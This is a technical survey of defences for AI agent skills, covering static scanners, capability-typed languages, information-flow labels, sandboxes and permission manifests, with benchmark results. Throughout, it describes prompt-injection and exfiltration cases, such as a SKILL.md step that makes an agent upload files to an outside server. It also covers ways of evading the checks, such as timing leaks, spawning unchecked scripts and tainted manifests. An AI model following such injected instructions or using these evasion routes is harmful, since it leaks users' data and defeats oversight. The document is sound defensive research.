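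Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, claims a soundness theorem for SkillFortify, a tool that compares what a skill can do with what it declares. The tool recognises eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, the shell and environment variables, and rates access to each as none, read, write or admin. It searches the skill for recognised patterns and raises the access level when it finds one. A web address implies at least read access to the network, a command for sending data implies write access, and a shell command implies write access to the shell.

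Let I(r) be the level the tool infers for resource r, D(r) the level the skill declares, and A(r) the highest level that any run of the skill actually uses. The theorem holds that if the tool reports no violation, no run will exceed the declared levels. The proof needs

A(r) ≤ I(r) ≤ D(r)

for every resource. The tool checks the right-hand part directly. For the left-hand part, the proof relies on a lemma which shows that when a skill matches a pattern, the level assigned to that pattern is high enough. But the proof also needs the converse, that whenever a skill can perform an operation, some pattern matches. The lemma does not establish this, and a list of keywords cannot. Under the published rules, a script that sends invoices through a package function, with no web address or sending command in its own text, could get a network level of none. It would then pass the check even if it declared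 no network access.

The published argument therefore does not prove the theorem for every possible run. Bhardwaj accepts a narrower version later in the paper, where the tool is "sound with respect to *the operations it extracts*". The tool does not model the order in which a program's lines can run. Bhardwaj treats commands assembled at run time and addresses read from a file as outside the theorem, not as counterexamples. This position is consistent, but the user must still establish that the tool extracted every relevant operation, which is most of the difficulty.

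Even complete extraction would not give the company the bound it wants, because SkillFortify's levels apply to the network as a whole. A skill permitted to write to the billing service is also permitted to write to anyone else. A separate information-flow check looks for an encoding step and outside network access in the same skill, but does not trace whether the encoded data reach the network. In Bhardwaj's test on 270 malicious skills, this check fired 44 times, always on skills that the pattern search had already flagged. Bhardwaj nevertheless claims in the paper's introduction that combining the two methods finds attacks that patterns alone miss.

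In the same test, SkillFortify found 250 of the 270 malicious skills, including every sample in six of the 13 attack types. It did worse on questions like the one about the host, finding only four of eight skills whose names imitated a well-known skill and none of eight that reused the name of a company's private one. As Bhardwaj explains, nothing inside a skill can show that its name is deceptive. The tool would need an outside list of legitimate names.

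### Instructions that redirect a script

The behaviour bound for the invoice script includes the claim that the script opens only the file its caller names. In a packaged skill, the caller is a model following SKILL.md, so a sentence in SKILL.md can determine which PDF the script opens, or direct it to a file that is not an invoice. The bound remains true, but it no longer protects the company's files.

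*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a skill for editing presentations. After the normal editing steps, SKILL.md required the agent to run a backup script on the finished file. The script uploaded any file it received to a fixed outside server. Read separately, the instruction looks like a routine backup step and the script like a simple upload tool. SkillFortify classified the skill as benign.

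Their own tool, SCS, tries to include the instructions in the program analysis. It splits SKILL.md into steps, and a language model translates each step into calls from a short list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script or sending a web request. Steps that involve none of these operations, such as advice on formatting, produce no calls. A conventional program checks the translation, rejects undefined variables and operations not on the list, and returns the errors to the model for correction. The tool then joins the translated instructions to a graph of the bundled scripts, so that a file named in the instructions becomes an argument in the code.

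Each variable in this graph carries a level of trust, a level of sensitivity and the set of operations that helped produce it. When values combine, the result takes the least trusted level, the most sensitive level and all the operations. These are Denning's rules with a third label added. Some operations have their own rules. For example, the reply to a web request takes its trust level from the address, as in the invoice table. Once the labels stop changing, fixed rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data entering a network request.

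SCS comes closer to the invoice table than the other tools, but its labels are meant for finding dangerous flows inside a finished skill, and it has no record of the pages the agent read. By default, the result of an operation starts at the most trusted level and loses trust only if the operation or its inputs require it. To use SCS for origin labels, the company would have to assign level 0 to the host name and the other fixed text that the agent could have taken from the page.

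The translation can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 400 steps from real skills, and each of five models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of them correctly. If errors occurred independently, the tool would translate a ten-step skill without a mistake only about half the time. Zhao and colleagues accept that their checks cannot remove this uncertainty.

Labels based on a correct translation can still be wrong, because the agent will later act on the original prose. A different model, or the same model in a longer conversation, may read a sentence differently from the model that translated it. The bound would be stronger if the agent ran the translation instead of following the prose. For the invoice skill, the script would then choose the file and perform every other operational step, and SKILL.md would contain little more than a description of the skill's purpose.

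### Harm within the permitted effects

Even after the analysis has covered the package and the instructions, and the bookkeeper has confirmed the host, the request might contain an account number that the agent copied from an example on the page. The invoice would go to the right billing service but into someone else's account. The analyser can report that level 0 text enters the request, but it cannot determine whose account it is without the company's records. The script might also send each invoice twice without any effect exceeding the bound.

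In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm of this kind a static scanner misses. Their tool scores a skill from 0 to 100 using five checks, which look for dangerous keywords, statistically unusual text, sensitive data flowing to the network, odd combinations of imported packages, and differences between what a skill declares and what its code does. They tested it on 266 adversarial skills covering 16 types of attack, and counted a score of 25 or more as a detection.

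| Class of attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful logic in the code | 209 | 68% |
| Damage to or misuse of the host computer | 37 | 35% |
| Manipulation through instructions or trust | 20 | 50% |

The scanner found 26 of 28 skills that stole data, but none of the 11 that destroyed files or access rights on the host. It found five of the 12 that relied on prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, and those five also contained code blocks that set off the keyword check. With only 11 destructive samples, the true detection rate for such skills could be as high as about a quarter. The team made all the samples itself, 199 of them by adding attacks to real benign skills, so skilled attackers might evade the scanner more often.

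Chen and colleagues explain that the destructive skills use the same ordinary calls as a legitimate clean-up script, so a scanner would have to determine what the call deletes and why. They treat this as a basic limit of static analysis, which seems right for the purpose of a deletion but less so for its target. Their data-flow check follows sensitive data towards the network and does not treat deletion as a sink. An analyser that treated it as one could at least show whether the name of the folder being deleted came from the user or from a web page, and the harness could ask for approval if it came from a web page.

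A scanner that flagged every deletion, installation and upload would catch more attacks, but it would also flag many normal skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *MALSKILLS*. Their tool uses parsing rules and a language model to find sensitive operations throughout a skill, including its instructions and configuration files. It identifies the file, address or command each operation uses, and links operations when data may pass between them. In one example, a troubleshooting skill contains a route that carries cloud credentials to an outside server, split across the instructions, a configuration file and a script.

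The final stage matches this graph against known attack patterns, and a language model then judges whether the behaviour is malicious. On 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, the full tool found 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five benign ones. Without the model's judgement, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 49. Removing the pattern matching but keeping the model left the full tool's results unchanged. The tracing supplies the evidence, but in this test the tool relied almost entirely on the model to distinguish attacks from benign skills that install software and contact a server.

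A clean result therefore gives only limited support for a trust label. Where the tracing is complete, the traced flows are facts about the program. But whether a flow is harmless is a model's judgment, and much of the text behind that judgment comes from the skill being examined.

### How accurate the scanners are

Most of these tools performed well in their developers' own tests. Zhao and colleagues then ran several of them on a common set of 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, which they had checked by hand. For tools that use a language model, the table gives averages over five models. The last column, which shows the share of benign skills flagged, and the share for SkillsMetric are derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

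| Scanner | Malicious found, developers' test | Benign flagged, developers' test | Malicious found, common set | Benign flagged, common set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 93% | 0% | 92% | 68% |
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% | 94% | 60% |
| SkillsMetric | 62% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI-Infra-Guard | None cited | None cited | 84% | 18% |
| SCS | Same as the common set | Same as the common set | 95% | 24% |

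SkillFortify found almost the same share of malicious skills in both tests, but it flagged none of the benign skills in its own benchmark and about 80 of 117 in the other test. This is probably because Bhardwaj generated the benchmark's benign skills to contain nothing suspicious. Bhardwaj warned that real skills, which routinely run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

The change for MalSkills is harder to explain. Its developers used a model the common test did not include, but both tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6. With that model, MalSkills found 70% of malicious skills and flagged 14% of benign ones in the developers' test. On the common set, it found 98% and flagged about 74%. The common set drew partly on the developers' own samples, so harder material may not explain all of the difference. The tool's version or settings may also have differed.

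SCS had the highest average accuracy, 85.6%, on a benchmark that its own developers assembled. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner, averaged 83.1%. It matched or beat SCS with three of the five models and fell well behind with only one, GPT-OSS-120B, but it used about four times as many tokens. So joining prose and code in one graph made little difference to the verdict with the better models. The graph's advantage for labelling is a checkable record of which value reached which operation.

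Scans of whole marketplaces give different results because malicious skills are rare there. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills, flagged 620 and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. If the tool had wrongly flagged 5% of benign skills, as in the benchmark, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The popular skills in the benchmark probably contain more installations and network requests than the average marketplace skill. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills, and its developers confirmed 627 as malicious after running the candidates and reviewing the results. Two publishers accounted for 88% of those, so the scan found many copies of a few campaigns. Neither scan measured how many malicious skills it missed.

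Static tracing also needs checking when the target is the agent itself, because running the agents confirmed only a small fraction of the routes that TrustProbe first traced.

All these tests check for malicious skills, so they are poorly suited to the invoice skill. The company's own agent wrote it, and the possible fault is a wrong address in a script that otherwise works. Wang and colleagues found that their false alarms clustered in skills with installation instructions, configuration steps and scheduled jobs. The invoice script installs a package, reads a credential and sends a file to an outside server, so a scanner might well flag it. But without a list of legitimate or known hostile addresses, the scanner would probably give the same result whether the host name was right or wrong.

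## Labels and limits enforced by the programming language

A static analyser must handle any script the agent writes, including scripts that generate new code as they run. A harness can avoid much of this work by accepting only skills written in a language whose compiler or interpreter tracks permissions and data. The agent must then write the invoice script in a form the language can check, and a script that fails the check never runs.

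### Capture checking in Scala 3

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harness of this kind called TACIT. An ordinary agent sends it short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose language, and TACIT compiles each program before running it. The programs can reach files, other computers and other programs only through capabilities, which are regular Scala objects. One object might give access to a single folder and another to a list of approved hosts.

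In most typed languages, a function's type records what the function takes and returns. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, also records the capabilities the function holds.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Pdf -> Text` | Takes a PDF, returns text and holds no capabilities |
| `Pdf ->{log} Text` | Takes a PDF, returns text and may use the log file |

A function that holds no capabilities is pure, meaning it can calculate a result but can't write a file, send a request or print anything. The list in braces must include every capability the function uses and may include others, so the harness can treat the list as an upper limit on what the function can do. If C is the set of capabilities in a skill's type and A is the set the company allows for the job, the harness accepts the skill when C ⊆ A.

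The compiler also stops a skill from keeping a capability for later. Suppose the harness opens a connection for one invoice and closes it afterwards. If a skill returns a function that still holds the connection, the function's type has to name the connection. That name has no meaning outside the block of code that opened the connection, so the compiler rejects the skill.

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program get around these types, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids them. The code can't use unchecked casts, which make the compiler treat a value as a different type; the language's module of unsafe operations; annotations that switch checks off; or reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name while it runs. Safe mode also makes the compiler track every change to stored data and allows calls to global library functions only if those functions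 are also safe. Under these rules, a skill no longer has the ambient authority of a normal script.

TACIT wraps secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can transform the wrapped value with the `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. If the program converts the value to text, it gets a row of asterisks. The program can also pass the value to a trusted local model, for example to summarise a contract, and the summary comes back wrapped. When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text and the agent's main model sees only asterisks.

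### The invoice skill as a typed function

In the simplified code below, the company supplies an object called `billing`, which can contact only the billing service's host. The skill receives the API key and the PDF in wrapped form, and `billing`'s `post` method, which is the company's own code, may unwrap them.

```scala
type SendInvoice =
  (Classified[Key], Classified[Pdf]) ->{billing} InvoiceNumber

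// The compiler accepts this version.
val send: SendInvoice = (key, pdf) =>
  val body = pdf.map(p => pack(p))
  billing.post(key, body)

// The compiler rejects this version.
val sendWithLog: SendInvoice = (key, pdf) =>
  key.map(k => log.append(k))
  val body = pdf.map(p => pack(p))
  billing.post(key, body)
```

The rejected version follows the documentation page's advice about debug logging. The function inside `key.map` uses the log file, so its type is `Key ->{log} Unit` (`Unit` means it returns nothing useful), but `map` requires a pure function, `Key -> Unit`. If the logging line were moved outside `map`, the skill would have only the asterisks to log, and the compiler would still reject the line because the skill's type allows only `billing`.

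The skill no longer contains the host name, provided that the company creates the `billing` object. In TACIT's published interface, the code that calls `requestNetwork` also specifies the hosts, so a script that made this call could request any host the page suggested. The type above prevents this because opening a connection requires a separate capability that is not listed in the braces. The bookkeeper still has to compare one host name with the contract, but that name is now in the company's code, which the page did not influence.

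The compiler accepts the skill even if `pack` puts a stranger's account number into the invoice or the skill calls `billing.post` twice. Odersky and colleagues say TACIT is not meant to prevent such errors.

### Security and task results

Odersky and colleagues tested whether secrets in a sample software project could reach the agent's output. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. They ran each model on all 131 trials both with and without the `Classified` wrapper.

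| Model | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it | Ordinary tasks done with the wrapper | Ordinary tasks done without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 11 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper probably didn't make Sonnet better at the tasks. Without it, Sonnet sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. The test also measured only secrecy, so a script that deleted the project without leaking anything would have passed.

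They also ran AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which hostile text tries to divert an agent doing banking, office, Slack or travel tasks. An attack succeeded in one of 1,926 trials, when the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. The other attacks may have failed mainly because the agent's main model never received the wrapped text that contained them. The type system may have contributed less. In the interfaces written for this test, actions such as sending money require no capability, and the models' instructions say that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, so the compiler seems to have treated these actions as pure.

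Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it.

Odersky and colleagues list two ways around the protection. A program could leak a secret one bit at a time by taking longer when the bit is 1. And if a program starts another program, Scala's types don't restrict what the second program does. There are machine-checked proofs for the basic type system behind capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode closes every gap.

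### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, describes a more flexible design in which a program calls a model at the point where it needs a result. (These are not the Zhao and colleagues who built SCS.) The call has the form `agent[T](task)`, where T is the type of the result. The model then writes code for that spot, and the compiler checks the code against T and the names and capabilities available there.

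The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model wrote a line that subtracted 50 from a balance and then a line that returned text where the program expected a number. Neither line ran, so the balance stayed at 100. An invoice script with the same mistake would not send the invoice, though a network failure could still stop a valid script partway through the job.

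A LACUNA skill is a function with a fixed type. Its body can be ordinary code, a request for the model to write new code on every run, or a mixture. If the model writes new code each time, a reviewer who reads the code from one run learns little about the next. But the type limits every run to the same capabilities, so a label attached to the type would remain accurate.

This flexibility seems to lower the success rate. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% in LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, though Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as "on par". Scala is unlikely to explain the difference, given TACIT's results on the same benchmark. LACUNA also had the model write the agent's control flow, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning.

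AgentDojo attacks succeeded in eight of 1,898 trials across two models. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the compiler confines the model's code to the capabilities in scope but can't detect misuse of them. If a developer grants a skill access to the whole network when it needs only one host, the type check will still let the skill contact any host.

### Labels carried by values at run time

Other designs attach a label to each value and check the labels while the program runs. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works, then adds further checks.

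CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts facts from it, such as an email address, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. When the plan calls a tool, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Hostile text can therefore change the address that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

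*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which works with an agent that chooses one tool call at a time. The agent's context has a label, and reading an untrusted page lowers the context's trust level and restricts later calls. If showing the model a tool's result would make the label more restrictive, FIDES puts the result into a variable that the model can pass on but not read. The model still sees all other results.

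Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, also keep one label for a whole run. The label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is the level of trust. When a tool adds data with the label (R′, t′), the new label is

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

This is Biba's low-water-mark policy with a set of readers added. Before a tool runs, APPA calculates the new label and checks it against the tool's requirements. If a tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single call, a monitor that checked only the current label would detect the ledger only after the email had been sent. APPA checks the result again before the model receives it.

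An APPA agent can start a child run to read an untrusted page without lowering the main run's label. The child reads the page and returns an answer in a predefined format that allows numbers within limits or a choice from a list, but no free text. For example, the agent could ask which host in the company's contracts the page refers to. A hostile page could make the child choose the wrong host, so APPA lets the company decide whether the answer counts as trusted.

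### When the program itself is tainted

These designs differ in what they assume about the program's author. Like CaMeL and FIDES, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a CaMeL plan, because the privileged model writes the plan from the user's request and doesn't see the untrusted text. But the agent wrote the invoice script after reading a page that anyone might have edited, so the assumption no longer holds if a later CaMeL plan uses the script.

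The amount of protection lost depends on how the harness reloads the script. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL's version of Python doesn't allow function definitions, so the natural choice is to register the skill as a tool. But then the script becomes part of the tool code, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The interpreter labels what enters and leaves the tool but can't track what happens inside.

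If the interpreter instead runs the script line by line, the problem is the fixed text in the script. In the scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues use, text written directly in a plan gets the most trusted level, and text that the quarantined model extracts gets the least trusted. A rule that allows requests only to trusted hosts would therefore block a host name when the agent first finds it on a page, but allow the same name once it is part of a saved script.

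The proofs behind these systems have the same gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL mathematically and proves a form of noninterference, which means that untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. In simplified form, for a program P with a trusted input t and any two untrusted inputs u and u′,

trusted part of P(t, u) = trusted part of P(t, u′).

The theorem has the same program on both sides. If the agent wrote the program after reading page d, the program depends on d and should be denoted P_d. The theorem doesn't compare P_d with the program that a different page would have produced. It also treats unlabelled values as trusted, including a host name typed into the script.

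However, labels that come from the data remain, whoever wrote the script. The company's file system can tag the PDF as readable only by the company and the billing service. A policy that checks readers will then stop the script from posting the PDF to a stranger's host, but one that checks whether the host name is trusted will not. A hostile script could still leak a secret through its branches, as in the earlier example of the odd and even digits, and a run-time monitor may miss this. A plan written from the user's request is unlikely to contain such a trick, but a tainted script might. In TACIT, the script could examine a wrapped secret only inside a pure function, which prevents this leak except through timing.

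The harness can also correct the label on the fixed text by giving every piece of text in the script the skill's origin label when it loads the skill. For the invoice skill, that label is 0. The table shows how this changes the outcome for four faults that the page could have caused. This assumes that the company has tagged its files and key with permitted readers and requires hosts and account numbers to be trusted.

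| Fault in the script | Typed skill with the company's `billing` object | CaMeL, script text trusted | CaMeL, script text at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the PDF to a stranger's host | Blocked | Blocked by the reader rule only | Blocked by both rules |
| Writes the key to a log file | Blocked | Blocked by the reader rule | Blocked by the reader rule |
| Puts a stranger's account number in the invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked by the trust rule |
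| Sends each invoice twice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The types in TACIT remain effective because Odersky and colleagues treat all submitted code as untrusted, even when the main model cooperates with the attacker. But the types limit only what the script can access, and the account number needs a label on the value itself. Types and value labels would work well together. A rule about the order of events could catch the duplicate invoice. APPA can require that an action has not already succeeded, and CaMeLoT can check such rules in a plan before the plan runs.

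APPA also treats the model as untrusted, but it assumes that each tool has an accurate contract describing the data it reads and the effects it has. If the agent writes the contract for its own skill from the same documentation page, this assumption fails in the same way as CaMeL's. A compiler could supply part of the contract instead, since the capabilities in a function's type don't depend on how the agent describes the function.

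Another possibility is to keep untrusted values out of the script from the start. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for several agents, in which one agent sends another instructions through one channel and values from tool outputs, with their labels attached, through a second. A saved skill is much like a message from one session to a later one, so the harness could store the host name beside the script as a labelled value. The privileged model could then write the script without seeing the page, leaving a placeholder for the host name. This works for a host name or an account number, but less well for the lines that build the request, because a model that doesn't know the service can hardly write them without reading an example.

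### What these languages cost

A company that adopted TACIT couldn't use the billing service's Python package in its skills. Someone would have to write a Scala version or a wrapper that a person has judged safe. Even the basic network functions would need work, since the published function for posting data accepts only text and has no argument for an authentication header. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the interfaces for the two τ²-bench domains are a few hundred lines each. Agents can help write these interfaces, but a person has to review them, because an interface that leaves out a capability makes a dangerous action look pure.

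CaMeL's restricted Python is easier for developers to learn, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that it keeps too many of Python's awkward features, including reflection and control flow that depends on errors. It proposes a new language with simple loops and labels built into the types. Odersky and colleagues object that models would have few examples of a new language to learn from. Scala partly shares this problem. In TACIT, at most 8% of programs needed a second attempt. In LACUNA, the compiler rejected 3.2% of the code that the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for retail tasks and 89% of its code for telecoms support. None of the rejected code ran, but the agent made no progress in most turns of the telecoms conversations.

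Strict labels also stop legitimate work. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 simulated office workflows, where GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the runs and no attack succeeded. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without child runs, and to 35% without the part of APPA that tells the agent how to get a blocked call approved. Two set-ups based on FIDES completed between 36% and 46% of runs across three models and let attacks through in about 30% of runs. However, the APPA team configured these set-ups themselves, and they lacked several of the rules that the workflows tested.

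APPA's approvals suit single actions better than saved skills. Each approval covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so every invoice needs its own approval. However, the approver can be a fixed rule, and the company could write one that allows posts to the host named in its contract.

The remaining drawback is that some jobs can't be done in the language at all. An agent often needs to install a package or run a command-line program, and TACIT allows this if the command is on a permitted list. The example in its interface documentation permits `pip` and `python`. A skill with that permission can start a Python script that reads any file and contacts any host that the process can reach, and the Scala compiler doesn't check the script. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific commands, such as `git diff`, and running the whole system in a sandbox where security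 is critical.

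## Sandboxes and permission manifests

When a Scala skill starts a Python script, the compiler can't check what the script does, but the operating system still controls which files it can open and which computers it can contact. A sandbox uses that control to give a program a limited view of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that engineers can build one on Linux from namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give a process its own file system, network and list of processes, while control groups cap its use of memory and processor time.

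These limits hold for any program. Let E(p, x) be the effects that program p has outside its own process when it runs on input x, and let G be the set of operations the sandbox permits. If every operation that reaches outside the process goes through a check that blocks anything not in G, then

E(p, x) ⊆ G for every p and every x.

The argument uses no facts about p, so it covers the billing package, commands that a script assembles as it runs, and even a script that an attacker wrote in its entirety. A script that nobody has read therefore has a known bound on its behaviour, G, while its origin label stays at 0.

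This bound is coarser than one from static analysis, which can show that the API key goes only into the request. A sandbox shows only that whatever the script does with the key stays within G. The bound fails if the skill can reach an unrestricted shell, a helper program outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel. The TrustProbe audit found gaps of this kind in deployed agents, whose approval rules often covered commands but not file reading. Network isolation around frontier AI agents also failed in 2026, so a company should test its filters before relying on them.

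### One call of the invoice skill

A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of the capabilities a skill declares. For the invoice skill, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "skill": "send_invoice",
  "read_files": ["the PDF named by the caller"],
  "secrets": ["BILLING_API_KEY"],
  "network_hosts": ["api.billing.example"],
  "time_limit_seconds": 30,
  "returns": "invoice number, at most 12 digits"
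}
```

Suppose a colleague asks the agent to bill a client. The agent picks the skill and passes it the path of a PDF. Before running anything, the harness compares the manifest with a policy that the company wrote. If M is the set of permissions in the manifest and P is the set the policy allows, the script gets

G = M ∩ P.

If the manifest lists something outside the policy, such as a second host, the harness can refuse the call or ask the bookkeeper.

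The harness then starts a new process for the script. The process can access only one company file, the PDF, and one credential, the billing key. The package version the company confirmed is already installed, so the script doesn't need to contact a package server. If the script still logs debug output as the page advises, it writes the key to a temporary folder that the harness deletes after the call. A time limit stops a script that hangs. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that manage networks. There, each skill call has limits on compute, memory and time, and a separate authorization engine decides which addresses it can reach.

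The process has no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to api.billing.example and drops the rest. The proxy also has to look up host names, because a lookup is itself a message to an outside computer. If the script encrypts its request, the proxy can normally see the host but not the contents. In a stricter set-up, the script sends the proxy an unencrypted request, and the proxy adds the key and encrypts the request, so no code in the sandbox holds the key.

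When the billing service replies, the script returns an invoice number. The harness checks that the number has at most 12 digits, labels it and passes it to the agent.

### How many skills share a sandbox

Jiang and colleagues call granularity the key design question for sandboxes. A harness can isolate each skill, each session or each trust tier.

| One sandbox for each | What the invoice script can reach | Main drawback |
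|---|---|---|
| Skill | Its own PDF, key and host | Every skill needs a manifest, and the harness has to carry data between skills |
| Session | Anything that any skill in the session needs | One bad skill can use the permissions of all the others |
| Trust tier | Anything that skills in the same tier need | A crowded tier has the same problem as a session |

The lowest-source rule puts almost every skill that an agent writes at level 0. If each level had one sandbox, these skills would all share one, which is little better than a sandbox per session. The invoice skill should therefore have its own sandbox.

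Tiers can still determine what the policy allows, and Jiang and colleagues propose four. In the first, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In the second, it also reads the instructions. In the third, the skill can act, but only with the user's approval for each action or inside a constrained sandbox. In the fourth, the skill acts without separate approvals. They warn that the second tier offers little protection unless the harness blocks tool calls while the model reads the instructions, which can otherwise lead the agent to act through its ordinary tools. The harness also has to assign the tier itself, since a skill's metadata could contain text meant to raise its tier.

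Strict isolation doesn't suit every skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill for editing documents may need to read and write arbitrary project files. It proposes setting the level of isolation by the capabilities each skill declares, so the editing skill could access the project folder while the invoice skill could access only one PDF. The main drawback would be the work of listing those capabilities.

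A sandbox around a script doesn't confine the instructions in SKILL.md, which the agent carries out with its own tools. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), OpenClaw has no sandbox boundary between a loaded skill and the part of the system that executes commands. NemoClaw instead puts the whole agent in a sandbox. An outer sandbox for the agent and an inner one for each script would confine both the scripts and the actions the agent takes when it follows SKILL.md.

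### Who writes the manifest

If the agent drafts the manifest when it writes the script, a wrong host name taken from the documentation will probably appear in both, and a filter that follows the manifest will permit a connection it should have blocked. Bhardwaj uses the term capability confinement for the guarantee that a skill in a sandbox can't exceed its declared permissions. A script that sends invoices to a stranger satisfies this guarantee if its manifest declares the stranger's host.

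The manifest is therefore a request for authority, and its trust level is 0, like the script's. Because G = M ∩ P, a tainted manifest cannot add permissions to P. It is harmless if the policy comes from someone else and is specific enough. A policy that allows "one billing host" would accept any host the manifest named, but a policy that allows only hosts in signed contracts would reject the wrong host. The bookkeeper or a fixed rule could check the host against the contracts.

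Evidence from marketplaces suggests that authors' declarations are unreliable even when the author is a person. Pandey and colleagues found that the allowed-tools field grants permission without restricting anything. They also examined what the files of 6,309 listings could do, and compared this with what happened when an agent ran nearly all of the listings in a sandbox.

| Capability | Listings whose files show it | Listings where a run used it | Usual error in authors' declarations |
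|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | About 50% | 8% | Left out |
| Outgoing network access | 31% | 5% | Left out |
| Credential access | 13% | 5% | The field has no term for it |

Only 22% of the declarations matched what the files could do. Understatement was the most common error, but 39% of the declarations listed more than the files needed. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found mostly excessive requests. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an app can't use a permission it hasn't requested but a skill can. If harnesses began to enforce manifests, skill authors would probably start asking for too much as well.

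The gap between the second and third columns also makes it hard to generate a manifest automatically. One sandbox run follows only a few paths through a skill, so a manifest based on it would omit permissions that other tasks need. A manifest based on the skill's files would include permissions that most tasks don't use. Neither method would catch a wrong host name, and static analysis wouldn't either.

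Most of the measured runs had no comparison run without the skill, so some of the recorded activity may have come from the agent. The researchers work mainly for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. The researchers suggest that an independent assessor could write each skill's capability profile and sign it for one exact version, but they haven't built or tested such a system.

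The case for profiling honest skills is stronger. Exposure measures how far a skill's capabilities reach. Among the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, four in five showed no sign of malicious intent severe enough for a threat verdict. A malware check would pass these skills without reducing what they can do.

### Careless and hostile mismatches

In the post *Trust No Skill*, researchers from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined why so many declarations are wrong. They compared the metadata of 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry with the skills' code and instructions, and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They classified 163,754 mismatches by cause, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to adversarial intent.

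The classification has several weaknesses. Fixed rules settled about two-thirds of the cases, and a language model judged the rest. According to *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), the paper behind the post, Claude Opus 4.6 both extracted capabilities and classified causes, so an error in the first step could carry over into the second. The researchers didn't run the skills to confirm the results, and the post calls the flagged skills candidates for review. The post also gives no cause for the other 86,952 mismatches, about a third of the total.

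The percentages are shares of mismatches, and one skill can have many. Of the skills in the registry, 21.8% had at least one mismatch labeled adversarial by the classifier. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 3.6% of their 2,362 listings from the same registry a few months later. Their sample left out unused skills, and the registry may have removed malicious ones in the meantime, but the sixfold gap suggests that the adversarial share depends heavily on the classifier's definition of "adversarial".

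If the harness enforces the manifest, it blocks any operation the manifest omits, whether the omission was careless or deliberate. This makes it less urgent to find out why a script and its manifest disagree. Someone can correct a careless manifest after the failed call.

### Checking each tool call

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, tested a system of this kind for packaged skills. (They are not the Pan and colleagues who built Anything2Skill.) They modelled it on Android's app manifests, which list the permissions each app requests. SkillGuard's permissions cover 21 kinds of object in eight groups, including storage, networks and secrets, and differ by operation, so fetching a web page and posting data need separate permissions. Each manifest entry specifies whether the harness should allow the operation, block it or ask the user, and can also limit the operation, for example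 to a particular folder.

To check the vocabulary, two researchers read 1,260 marketplace skills and marked every object that the instructions told an agent to use. They found 1,408 mentions in 784 skills, and the vocabulary had a term for all but one. The vocabulary is therefore broad, but it may not be precise enough to set useful limits, because a single permission to post data can cover every host on the web.

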